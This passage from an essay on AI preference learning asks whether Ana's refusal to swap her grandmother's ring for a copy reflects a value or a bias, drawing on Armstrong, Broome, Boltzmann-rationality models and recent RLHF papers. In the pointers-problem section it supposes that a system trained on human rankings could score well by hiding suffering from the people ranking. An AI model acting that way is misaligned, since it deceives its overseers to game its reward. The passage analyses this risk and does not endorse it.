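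Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it should prove, and he was right. If his hypothesis is true, adding the list of biases to the shortest program for the policy makes it almost no longer. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but said that nobody had found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, which counts against the hypothesis. This is weak evidence, because high Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to verify, as Goldblum and colleagues note, and so failing to find a short program does little to show that none exists. The information argument doesn't settle Conjecture 9, which remains open.

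Armstrong answered the point about physics by saying that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to finding Ana's policy. With unlimited data and reasoning power, they would be finished, while a preference learner would still have to divide the policy into wants and errors. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also care about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't learn that from a complete record of events. Another participant drew a better distinction by noting that the laws of physics act repeatedly on new states, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of what they do, whereas Ana's planner has only ever worked on one reward function.

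Kokotajlo also objected that reversed signs are not a special case. Any theory can be given two changes that cancel out, so if Occam's razor can't handle such changes, it should be useless everywhere. Armstrong replied that it works elsewhere, which shows that preferences are different. He did not explain the difference, but it is easy to find. Two theories that always make the same predictions are equally good for prediction, whatever signs they contain. But an assistant takes the reward function out of the decomposition and pursues it without Ana's planner, so if the reward function's sign is wrong, the planner's sign no longer cancels it.

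Armstrong's most useful answer doesn't depend on Conjecture 9. Two bits of information would exclude all the trivial decompositions, but others almost as bad would take their place. A designer who added enough information to exclude those too would have specified the right decomposition by hand. Armstrong thinks our *theory of mind*, a ready sense of what others want and where they go wrong, makes the right decomposition look simple to us, although it would be very hard to write as code.

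One reader of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* proposed two further tests: a person should do much better than chance at getting what she wants, and her planner should be quick to run. The first test removes the zero-reward account and the reversed greedy one, but the greedy account passes because on that account Ana always gets what she wants. The reader meant the second test to remove accounts that turn every bias into a goal, which the reader thought would be slow to compute, but a greedy planner that can read the reward function's code might pass this test as well. Neither test separates the value reading from the bias reading, because both planners need only a quick sum and Ana does much better than chance on both readings. On the value reading, she always makes the best choice. On the bias reading, if every offer from 0 to 160 units is equally likely, she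 gains about 69 units on average, compared with 40 if she tossed a coin and 80 if she always swapped.

The hypothesis that would let a designer rely on simplicity is also unproved, and Kokotajlo, who proposed it, suspected that Occam's razor isn't enough. He expected that better theories of the mind would explain behavior with many components, and that people would have to argue about which of them an assistant should serve and which it should correct. He also worried that the shortest program for someone's behavior might be a bizarre one that simulates a simple universe until its inhabitants write out that person's policy, and then copies it.

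### Where to put the 60 units

Neither Armstrong nor Kokotajlo discussed originals. The application to Ana doesn't depend on which of them is right about Conjecture 9, because the value and bias readings are both sensible.

Each reading can be written as a short program in which a planner scores the options and picks the highest. If there is a tie, it picks the ring she has.

| Reading | Reward for an option | Planner's score |
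|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 + cash + 60 if original | Reward |
| Bias | 40 + cash | Reward + 60 if original |

The programs have the same parts, since "history counts" in the reward function and "add a premium for originals" in the planner are the same few symbols stored in different places. The list of Ana's errors is also short. She makes none on the value reading, and on the bias reading she loses the cash she was offered whenever she keeps the ring. The long, irregular list of errors behind Conjecture 9 covers a whole human life, and this preference adds only one entry to it.

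We can sometimes infer a person's motives by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. Kokotajlo gives the example of someone who professes to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We could suppose that he does care and find a separate excuse for each fact, or that he wants his friends to think he cares. The second account is much shorter, and Kokotajlo thinks that is a good reason to believe it. But we can't choose between the two readings of Ana this way, because neither needs a string of excuses.

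Looking at more of her possessions would not help either. If she also prefers the originals of her father's watch and her childhood blanket, one general rule about originals can replace three separate ones, but that rule can go in either the reward function or the planner. If she doesn't care whether a moon rock is original, the exception adds the same complexity in either place.

Tracing the preference to something the learner already believes about Ana does not break the tie. Suppose she demands too much for everything she owns, and the learner has already classed this as an error. It can then explain her attachment to the ring without making its model more complex. But she may simply be fond of her belongings, in which case the whole pattern, including her attachment to the ring, belongs in the reward function. The learner still has to decide between a bias and a value, and its answer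 now affects everything she owns.

That leaves small differences between programming languages. A language with a built-in library of human biases might make the bias reading three bits shorter, and a simplicity prior would then favor that reading by eight to one, while a language with built-in terms for family history might do the reverse. Lattimore and Hutter warn that the choice of language can matter a lot for short strings, and a single 60-unit term is very short. The designer who chose the language would therefore also set the learner's starting odds on whether Ana is making a mistake, perhaps without noticing.

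## Deciding whether an original and its copy are the same outcome

Before a learner can compare accounts of Ana, its designer has to decide what it records about the things she chooses between. So far the learner could distinguish the ring from the copy because keeping and swapping were separate actions, and a reward function could give each its own reward. A designer could instead attach rewards to what Ana ends up with, described by a list of features. The learner could then distinguish the ring from the copy only if the list included a feature on which they differ.

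### What the learner records

Suppose the list covers only physical form and cash. If Ana keeps her ring, the learner records a ring of a certain form and 0 units. If she takes the copy plus 40 units, it records a ring of the same form and 40 units. A function can't give two values to the same input, so no reward function defined on this list can value the original ring above the copy, however strongly Ana prefers it.

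The learner's data still include Ana's refusal of the 40 units. She happily takes 40 units when nobody asks for the ring in return, so a dislike of small sums of money can't explain the refusal. No reward function fits both choices, so the learner has to attribute the refusal to the planner. It may infer that Ana irrationally clings to whatever she already has. If someone then switches the rings and she pays to get hers back, the learner's data show her giving up cash for a ring just like the one she is holding. A learner that allows only random mistakes will treat all this as noise, even though she does it every time.

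Once provenance is on the list, a reward function can value the two rings differently or equally, so both the value reading and the bias reading are possible. Leaving provenance out rules out the value reading before the learner has seen Ana do anything. That makes it a normative assumption, even if the aim is only to save memory. Leaving scenery out of a route planner would be the same kind of assumption about the driver who likes the lake.

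If we try to solve this by recording everything, the learner can explain any choice as a preference for some recorded detail. Philosophers of decision theory have argued about this problem for decades.

### Broome's argument

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice, which Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he also prefers mountaineering to staying home. These circular preferences break the rule of *transitivity*, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

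Maurice explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, while going to Rome instead would be merely cultured. He therefore treats staying home as two different outcomes. He ranks staying home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying home as a coward.

If only physical form counts, Ana's preferences go in a circle too. She prefers her ring to the copy plus 40 units, she prefers the copy plus 40 units to the copy alone, and the copy alone is the same outcome as her ring. Counting the two rings as different outcomes removes the circle, as a similar distinction did for Maurice.

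But anyone with circular preferences can use this defense. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and then his preferences aren't circular either. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that unlimited redescription leaves decision theory with no content.

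Broome concluded that something must limit the redescriptions. He proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one of them. He also gave a version of the rule that lets people draw any distinction but requires them to be indifferent when the distinction justifies no preference. A designer could build in the first version by merging the two rings into one outcome, or the second by keeping them separate and forcing their rewards to be equal, with the same effect on Ana.

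*Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) argues that moderate Humeanism, a view that goes back to Hume, is unstable. A moderate Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own, though some combinations are. Broome writes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou, 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*). If she lets people distinguish outcomes however they like, no combination of preferences is ever inconsistent, but if she forbids some distinctions, she is calling certain preferences irrational in themselves.

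Consistency alone therefore can't show that someone is irrational. Ana's circular preferences count against her only if we have already decided that she has no reason to prefer the ring because her grandmother wore it.

### Who says what justifies a preference?

To apply Broome's rule, we seem to need to know already which preferences are rational, which is what we wanted the rule to help us find out. Filipović makes this objection with a variation on the Maurice example, in which Maurice knows that if he stays home he'll watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. Feeling silly makes staying home a different outcome if it makes staying home worse in a way that can justify a preference, but whether it does is the point in dispute. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of holding Fiat instead of Volkswagen shouldn't.

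For Broome, a difference between outcomes counts if it makes one of them better or worse, and staying home as a coward is worse than just staying home. He accepts that this test depends on judgments of value, and his argument against the moderate Humean is meant to show that any test with content must. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity if we have some other way of finding out what is good. It doesn't help a preference learner, which can't infer from Ana's choices how good it is to own a grandmother's ring.

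Kevin Kelly and his critic in The New Atlantis disagree about whether having belonged to our father makes a watch better to own. It may be a hard fact that only one watch belonged to our father, but the critic needs this further claim to justify refusing to swap it for a copy. After all, it may also be a hard fact that only one of the watches left the factory on a Tuesday, and nobody thinks that justifies refusing. Kelly could accept all these facts and still reject the critic's claim.

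Another possible rule is to treat outcomes as different whenever the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin find this more defensible than Broome's rule, though they doubt that anyone can always discover a person's actual preferences. They draw it from the philosopher James Dreier, who would simply ask Maurice whether he cares about being a coward. Dreier also warned that a story that would make someone's choices rational may not be the reason behind them. His warning applies to Ana, because the value reading is such a story. But a learner can't use the rule to choose between the two readings of Ana's choices, because applying it requires knowing whether she actually prefers the original or only chooses as if she did, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

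Mamou thinks Broome expects too much of decision theory. The theory takes a description of the outcomes as given, assumes that it includes everything the person cares about, and only then tests for consistency. Choosing the description requires some other theory. Mamou's example is a well-known experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a gamble that might save everyone, but they prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as 400 deaths. Psychologists call this inconsistent because they treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as the same outcome. Few people would object to that, but people do object to treating an original and its copy as the same outcome. No theory yet settles that question, and until one does, whoever writes the learner's list of features decides it.

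### Three ways to change the price of chocolate

Armstrong came to a similar view while thinking about machine learning. His post *Three anchorings* compares three situations in which one detail changes and so does the price that people will pay for chocolates:

- **A random number.** Experimenters ask people for the last two digits of their social security number, then whether they would pay that many dollars, then what they would really pay. The digits influence the answer, an effect called anchoring.
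- **A rude vendor.** One vendor has ordinary manners and another is very rude. Armstrong hasn't run this experiment but is confident that people would pay the rude vendor less.
- **Taste.** One batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and the delicious one sells for more.

A learner that sees only prices sees the same pattern in each case. But nearly everyone calls the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of taste a preference, and people disagree about which of these the effect of the rude vendor is.

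Prices alone don't make anchoring a mistake. A reader of a related post, *Normative assumptions*, pointed out that someone who enjoyed naming prices close to a number he had just heard might gladly pay extra to do so. Similarly, someone might enjoy the trades in a *money pump*, a series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leaves him steadily poorer. He would be paying for entertainment, so the pump wouldn't prove him irrational, though people often treat money pumps as proof of irrationality. Ana's prices don't even allow a money pump, because a dealer would have to pay her more than 60 units to take her ring and she would pay at most 60 to get it back.

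Armstrong concludes that logic is only part of what we mean by rationality. We also need to know which situations are the same in every way that matters, and so "rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". This is close to Broome's rule. We call anchoring a bias because we know, from our sense of what people care about, that hearing a number can't make the chocolates worth more.

In the same post he makes a rough suggestion about where this sense comes from. People tell stories about themselves that feature a few deep emotions, and they dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks. Anchoring experiments take place in calm rooms with nothing at stake except chocolate, so no deep emotion can explain the change in price. An insult does involve emotion. If the whole exchange were broadcast to the world, Armstrong would consider it perfectly rational to pay less to someone who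 had insulted you. (He later tried to model anchoring and taste as different processes inside the mind.)

Provenance seems closest to the case of the rude vendor. The rude vendor's chocolates could be identical to the polite vendor's and differ only in how the buyer got them, so someone who pays less for them already cares a little about an object's history. By Armstrong's emotional standard, the case of Ana's ring is closer to taste, because family and memory are central to the stories people tell about themselves. Preferring an original saw to a perfect copy would be closer to the case of the random number.

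People's own valuations roughly follow this line. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) ran six experiments in which people rated objects made by hand, by machine or by software. How an object was made affected its value when people saw it as symbolic, like a work of art, but not when they saw it as merely useful or attractive. The researchers' explanation is that an artwork embodies its maker's expression at the moment of making. That doesn't cover the ring, which Ana's grandmother wore but didn't make. They say people value things like childhood toys and Kennedy's briefcase for a different reason, their association with something of worth. Still, the pattern is some evidence that caring about provenance is unlike anchoring, since a random number would presumably change the price people put on a saw as easily as the price they put on a sculpture.

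It wouldn't persuade Kelly, whose complaint was already about sentimental objects. Armstrong hoped that learners could rely on people's general agreement about what is irrational. But he admitted that people and cultures would resolve the unclear cases very differently, and preferences for originals are one such case.

### The same picture with two labels

Research on AI art has produced a version of Ana's problem in which the two objects are identical. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They asked more than 240 people to tell these from human paintings, and kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI-made. Every picture in the three main experiments came from this set, so only the label varied, naming either a human or an AI as the creator.

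In the first experiment, 65 people saw 40 of the paintings in pairs, one labeled as human work and the other as AI work. The researchers swapped the labels for half of the participants, so each painting appeared equally often under both. People liked the paintings less when they thought an AI had made them. In the second experiment, which used 30 paintings, this gap was much smaller among viewers who had to keep a four-digit number in mind while looking. In the third, which used 24, adding a description of about 30 words to each painting also narrowed the gap, and chance alone would produce a change that large less than once in a thousand tries.

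The design is good evidence that the label caused the difference in ratings, because the pictures couldn't have. Wang and colleagues call the difference a "negative bias", which also assumes that who made the picture isn't part of the outcome. A researcher who recorded "a painting by a person" and "a painting by a machine" as different outcomes could call the same ratings a preference for human art. Wang and colleagues partly concede this. They say that some people rate AI art lower because they worry about artists' jobs or about companies using artists' work without consent, and that these are value judgments, not misunderstandings.

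Interpreting the other two experiments still requires the assumption. If the gap grows when people can concentrate, it probably isn't a reflex, but it could reflect either a value or a bias. Viewers may care more about the maker the more they think about it, or thinking may give a prejudice more time to affect their judgment. The written descriptions may have corrected an error or given viewers something new to like in the pictures labeled as AI work.

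Other researchers describe the result differently. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, review many experiments of this kind and call the result a "human premium", though they also write of bias against AI art. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, another review, lists the lower ratings for AI art in a table headed "Biases", alongside people's assumption that AI images are typically abstract. Anyone can check that assumption by looking at many AI images, but no number of images would show that a person is wrong to like human paintings more.

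The two outcomes may not even be identical. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis that found the AI label seems to affect how people process basic visual features such as color and brightness. If so, the same picture looks slightly different depending on its label, and even someone who thinks only the viewer's experience matters would have to count the two outcomes as different.

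### Valuing what nobody can see

Even if the designer decides that provenance matters and adds it to the learner's list, there is a further difficulty, which the AI researcher John Wentworth calls the *pointers problem*. People's wants are about things in their own model of the world, many of which they never directly observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country the pictures hardly show. He would much prefer the world without it, but he ranks the two about equally because he doesn't notice the genocide. *The pointers problem distilled* concludes that a system trained on such rankings would serve people's estimates of what they value, and could do well by hiding the suffering.

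The same problem arises on a small scale with Ana's ring. If an assistant shows her both rings without saying which is which and asks which she likes more, she will have no preference, because she can't tell them apart. The assistant could conclude that she doesn't care where a ring came from. To ask a better question, it would already have to know that a ring's history might matter.

Chen and colleagues analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged, without being told, whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, and also named a favorite. AI had made 26 of the pictures. Among the 9,152 people who judged their own favorite, 76.6% thought it was human work, compared with 54.6% of everyone else judging the same pictures. With the person and the picture held fixed, a picture was 22.1 percentage points more likely to be judged human if it was the person's favorite. Chen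 and colleagues can't tell from these data whether people enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it or take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did.

The test also grouped people by their opinion of AI art. In every group, including the most hostile, between 33.5% and 40.8% of people chose an AI picture as their favorite and believed a human had made it. A learner that recorded only the pictures and the choices would give these people more AI art, and they would probably be pleased with it. That serves them well if they care only about the picture. If they also care who made it, the learner is giving them something they don't want, and they won't complain, like Ana with a swapped ring.

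Adding the right feature to the list is also hard, because the learner's model may contain nothing that matches what Ana has in mind. Suppose a jeweler once replaced the ring's worn band and kept the stone. The model could include the complete history of every atom in the ring without settling whether it still counts as her grandmother's. Ana herself may not know, if the question has never come up.

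## Deciding what kinds of mistake people can make

Even if the designer puts provenance on the list, so that a reward function can assign different values to Ana's ring and its copy, the learner can't work out what the ring is worth to her until someone decides how her choices can go wrong. Most designers assume *Boltzmann rationality*, meaning that people choose better options more often and make only random errors.

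### Two unknowns and one threshold

Let *d* be how much more reward Ana gets from the original than from the copy. Let *b* be her label error, the amount her planner adds to anything labeled original. On the value reading, *d* is 60 and *b* is 0, and on the bias reading it is the other way round. When someone offers her the copy plus *c* units for the ring, her planner compares *d* + *b* with *c*. The Boltzmann rule turns this comparison into a probability:

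P(keep) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(*d* + *b* − *c*)</sup>)

The rationality parameter, *β*, measures how reliably Ana picks the option with the higher score. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random. As *β* grows, her behavior approaches that of the Ana described so far, who always picks the higher-scoring option. With a *β* of 0.1, she keeps the ring 88% of the time when offered 40 units, 50% of the time at 60 and 12% of the time at 80.

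With enough of these choices, a learner can work out *β* from how steeply the percentages fall, and *d* + *b* from the offer at which Ana is evenly split. But the formula contains *d* and *b* only as a sum, so any pair that adds up to 60 gives the same percentages at every offer. For example, *d* could be 100 and *b* could be −40, which would mean that Ana treasures the ring even more than her choices suggest. The sum is *identifiable*, meaning that the data can determine it given the assumptions, but *d* and *b* are not identifiable separately.

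The standard Boltzmann rule has no *b*, which is the same as setting *b* to zero. The learner then infers that *d* is 60, meaning that Ana values the original. The rule guarantees that her preference counts as a value, and it would count any other steady habit as a value too. If the designer sets *d* to zero instead, her preference automatically counts as a bias, as it did when provenance was left off the list.

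The randomness can also be interpreted in two ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same formula for people who never err, by assuming that each option's reward includes a part that varies from one occasion to the next and that only the chooser can see. When Ana accepts 40 units, as she does 12% of the time, an economist can say that she preferred the cash that day, whereas under the Boltzmann assumption as defined here, she made a mistake.

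### Splitting the 60 units in advance

A designer who doesn't want to set either number to zero can give the learner a prior for each, meaning a statement of which values are plausible before it sees any choices. Suppose both priors are normal distributions (bell curves) centered on zero, and that *d* and *b* are independent. Once the learner knows that they add up to 60, its best estimate of *d* is

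60 × (variance of *d*) / (variance of *d* + variance of *b*)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically is from its average. If the designer thinks that tastes for originals vary a lot and label errors only a little, she might choose standard deviations of 30 for *d* and 10 for *b*. The variances are then 900 and 100, so her estimate of *d* is nine tenths of the 60 units, or 54. If she swaps the standard deviations, the estimate is 6.

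An assistant that acts on the estimate of 54 would trade the ring for the copy and 55 units, which is close to what Ana would do herself. One that acts on the estimate of 6 would trade it for the copy and only 7 units.

In both cases the learner remains unsure of *d*, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 units, and more choices will not reduce that uncertainty. Ana's behavior also cannot show which designer had the better prior, because both priors give the sum a standard deviation of about 32, so both designers would have found a threshold of 60 equally surprising.

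To take the standard deviations from data on other people, the designer would first have to separate *d* from *b* for them. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models on the judgments of many annotators, shows what such data can contribute. It divides each annotator's bias into the group's average and that person's deviation from it. The average can move into the reward function without changing any prediction, but the deviations can't, because the reward function doesn't depend on who is answering.

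Suppose Ana's evenly split offer is 60 units and her sister's, for a similar ring, is 20. This method could show that Ana is 20 units above their average of 40 and her sister 20 below, but the 40 could be a shared taste or a shared error. Even the differences count as errors only because the method gives everyone the same reward function. If the sisters do share one, at least one of them must be making a mistake, so any differences in taste would look like differences in error.

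Without a term for *b*, the learner includes any steady error in the inferred rewards. Random errors cancel out over many choices, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that training is likely to absorb errors that push raters in a consistent direction. Its example is a shift from choosing one response 50% of the time to 53%. With Ana's *β* of 0.1, a shift of that size would add about 1.2 units to her inferred reward. If her 60 units are an error, they are the same effect on a larger scale.

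An observer can also confuse an error with a fact about the world. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone choosing among slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out half the time, and the player notices every win but mistakes one loss in five for a win. The machine seems to him to pay 60% of the time, so he plays exactly like someone who makes no such mistake at a machine that really does pay 60%. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only which machines people play can do no better than guess which player is biased. Their proof covers errors that don't depend on what the player already believes. This observer could learn more by looking up the payout rates, but Ana's learner already knows everything about her world and still can't tell *d* from *b*.

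### Errors written in by hand

Researchers can model specific errors that psychologists have documented instead of using one all-purpose error term. By 2019 they had built learning algorithms that allow for people who give too much weight to the near future, are sensitive to risk, or misunderstand what their actions will do.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) classified such errors by the part of the Bellman equation that each one changes. The equation gives the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of whatever is likely to follow. An optimist, for instance, overrates the probability of good outcomes, and a shortsighted person gives too little weight to what comes later. Chan and colleagues simulated people with these errors in 20 small random worlds, with 64 possible reward functions in each, and tested how well a learner could infer the right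 one.

The researchers simulated people because there is no independent record of a real person's true rewards. If experimenters collected pairs of behavior and true rewards from real people, they ask, "how did we, the experimenters, infer the reward functions from the people?" Experimenters with a mistaken theory of human error would use it to infer the rewards, and the theory would then appear correct when tested against them.

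A learner that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behavior and kept its initial guess. Knowing the right kind of error was often enough for it to do much better, even if it was wrong about the error's strength. Some errors made people's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap between two cars however much she cared about speed, so the learner learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her behavior gave the learner about one bit of information, enough to cut four equally likely possibilities to two.

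Ana's label error doesn't help in this way. It moves her threshold by its own size, so a learner that correctly assumes she makes this kind of error but misestimates its size by 10 units will also be wrong by 10 units about what she wants. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that someone who misperceives rewards, for example by feeling losses too strongly, behaves exactly like someone who has different rewards and perceives them correctly.

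Some errors produce behavior that a simple taste can't reproduce. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tend to overlook ice on the road, and tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain the driving by adding a reward for ice. The fit was poor. The inferred driver steered more erratically than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly avoided a patch of ice that the original often crossed. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the test allowed only a few adjustments, but it shows that we can sometimes tell tastes from errors if we consider only a restricted list of them. We can't do so for Ana as long as the list includes both a taste for originals and a label error, because the two produce exactly the same behavior.

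### Learning the errors from examples

If nobody can list all human errors in advance, perhaps a learner could discover them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They accepted that a learner cannot do this without assumptions, and looked for the weakest ones that might work.

They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so her errors in one task help predict her errors in another. They also made one of two further assumptions, either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal in all of them.

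The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The 12 simulated people included an error-free one, a shortsighted one, an overconfident one, and two who gave too much weight to the near future. Half of the 12 also made random errors. A neural network served as the planner. It took in a maze and its rewards and produced a policy. When some rewards were known, the learner trained this network on 7,000 mazes, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behavior in 1,000 others. When none were known, it first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

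Shah and colleagues scored each method by letting a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

| How the learner treated errors | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed there were none | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned them from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned them, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
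| Learned them, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the person's errors therefore worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The version in the bottom row demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. When the person made no errors, it predicted 72% of her moves in rearranged mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner, even though it had learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

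Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the neural network planned poorly. With an exact planner, the learner scored 98.1% on the error-free person, compared with about 87% with the networks. Its score with the exact planner fell to 8.7%, though, when the person made Boltzmann errors that it didn't allow for. They concluded that designers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human error.

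The engineering has improved since then. Banerjee and colleagues used a ready-made driving network as their planner and ran it in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. Twelve minutes of simulated driving per person was enough for them to estimate what each driver tended to overlook. But they also specified for the learner what the drivers wanted, and left inferring wants and errors together to later work.

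Suppose Ana has the same label error, *b*, for every original she owns, and that she gives up her father's watch for a perfect copy only if she gets more than 25 units on top. If the learner is told that the two watches are worth the same to her, then *b* is 25 and *d* for the ring is the remaining 35. If it is told that she wants the original watch 25 units more than the copy, then *b* is 0 and *d* for the ring is the full 60. The known task determines *b* and *d* only because someone has already decided whether her preference for the original watch is a bias. Tasks without originals avoid this problem, but even if the learner is told exactly what Ana wants from a maze, her choices there won't show what she adds to an object labeled original.

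Assuming that Ana is close to optimal may not rule out either reading. On the bias reading, she still earns 86% of what she could (69 units out of 80, by the earlier count), which may well count as close. The method in the table uses the assumption differently, starting from a perfect planner and changing it only where it doesn't fit the data. Ana's choices require no change, because a *d* of 60 explains them all. The method would therefore adopt the value reading, as it would for any consistent habit that it could describe as a taste.

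### People who are still learning

Several 2026 papers replace or adapt the Boltzmann assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* includes a version for someone who doesn't yet know what she likes, such as a person trying out film genres. She follows the Boltzmann rule, but uses her current estimates of the rewards instead of the true rewards. The paper assumes that her estimates approach the true rewards, so her average error shrinks toward zero over time.

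The learner can then estimate the difference in reward between two actions just by counting how often she takes each. It divides one count by the other, takes the logarithm and divides by *β*. The paper proves that the learner's average error also shrinks toward zero, as long as she keeps taking every action often enough.

At an offer of 40 units, Ana keeps the ring about 88 times for every 12 times she swaps it. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2, and dividing by a *β* of 0.1 gives 20. The ring must then be worth 20 units more to her than the copy plus 40 units, so *d* is 60. This assumption about mistakes, like the paper's assumption of shrinking losses discussed earlier, rules out the bias reading because it doesn't allow for a permanent error.

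The method would give a different result if, after handling many perfect copies, Ana became evenly split at 10 units and stayed there. The learner would eventually infer that the original had always been worth only 10 units more and that the other 50 were a beginner's mistake. That explanation makes sense for someone discovering which films she likes, but Ana's attachment may have faded along with her grief. The method can't represent that possibility because it assumes that the true rewards never change.

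### Discounting suspicious answers

Another approach keeps the Boltzmann rule but gives each answer its own *β*. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models in which people compare pairs of responses and a learner infers a reward function from their choices. A second language model acts as a judge, estimating the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

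*β* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*θ* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *θ* is the level of suspicion at which *β* falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With *θ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, an answer the judge considers 10% likely to be biased gets a *β* of 0.98, and one it considers 90% likely to be biased gets 0.02, so it barely counts.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke known errors, such as judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. They deliberately corrupted the training data so that three out of four comparisons favored the biased answer. On the larger of their two question sets, the model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed *β*, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted *β*. The gain depended heavily on how well the judge recognized each kind of bias. The model's accuracy rose by over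 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which the judge did little better than guessing.

Fixed values of *β* failed whether they were high or low, and Ana's formula may explain why. Lowering *β* for all her choices makes her look more erratic, but the formula still has her evenly split at 60 units. To move the estimate, the learner has to give her refusals less weight than her acceptances. Horter and colleagues do something similar, because their judge considers the chosen option as well as the question.

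The method's conclusion about Ana therefore depends on the judge. If the judge doesn't treat keeping a grandmother's ring as a mistake, her refusals count in full and *d* comes out at 60. If it treats them as irrational clinging, they hardly count. Her acceptances still show that *d* isn't much above 60, but almost nothing shows that it isn't far below. The learner then falls back on its prior, which is a weaker result than finding that *d* is zero.

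Each question in the experiments also had a right or least biased answer, which Ana's case lacks. The researchers used these answers to choose *k* and *θ*. They also gave the judge 20 labeled examples of each bias, so they could reverse its verdicts where it tended to get them backward. To do the same for originals, someone would have to label 20 refusals like Ana's as biased or unbiased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational, and no such experiment has shown that it is irrational to want the ring your grandmother wore.

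### Teaching people to fit the model

The remaining approach keeps the learner's assumptions and changes how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had participants compare pairs of routes in a delivery game. A vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A learner might assume that people prefer the route that collects more points, or the one that shows better decisions. These can differ, since a vehicle can pick up a coin while driving away from its destination. The researchers tried to make people's answers fit whichever assumption the learner used.

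Showing participants each route's score under the chosen assumption worked for both assumptions, with about 40 people per group. Teaching people to calculate the score themselves also worked for both, with ten people per group, though in an unfamiliar game the lesson about good decisions no longer made a difference. The simplest method was to change the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, only the wording about outcomes had a reliable effect, and it was small.

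Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward function. This is believable in their game because they taught everyone what each object was worth before asking anything. They could also check the rewards a learner inferred from the answers against the true ones. The inferred rewards were not always better. People who had learned to add up the points gave answers that fitted the assumption more closely, but the learner inferred worse rewards from them.

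Suppose someone trains Ana to compare rings by their material and workmanship, and she now says she would take the copy for a single unit of cash. A learner that assumes provenance doesn't matter fits her answers and infers that *d* is zero. But the training may have removed a label error of 60 units, or taught her to leave out something she still wants, or she may have stopped wanting it. Training that encouraged her to think about who wore each ring could instead keep her threshold at 60, and a learner that assumes *b* is zero would then count all 60 units as value. To train away only her errors, the instructor would need to know how much of the 60 units is *b*.

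## Preferences that rest on beliefs, and what experiments can show

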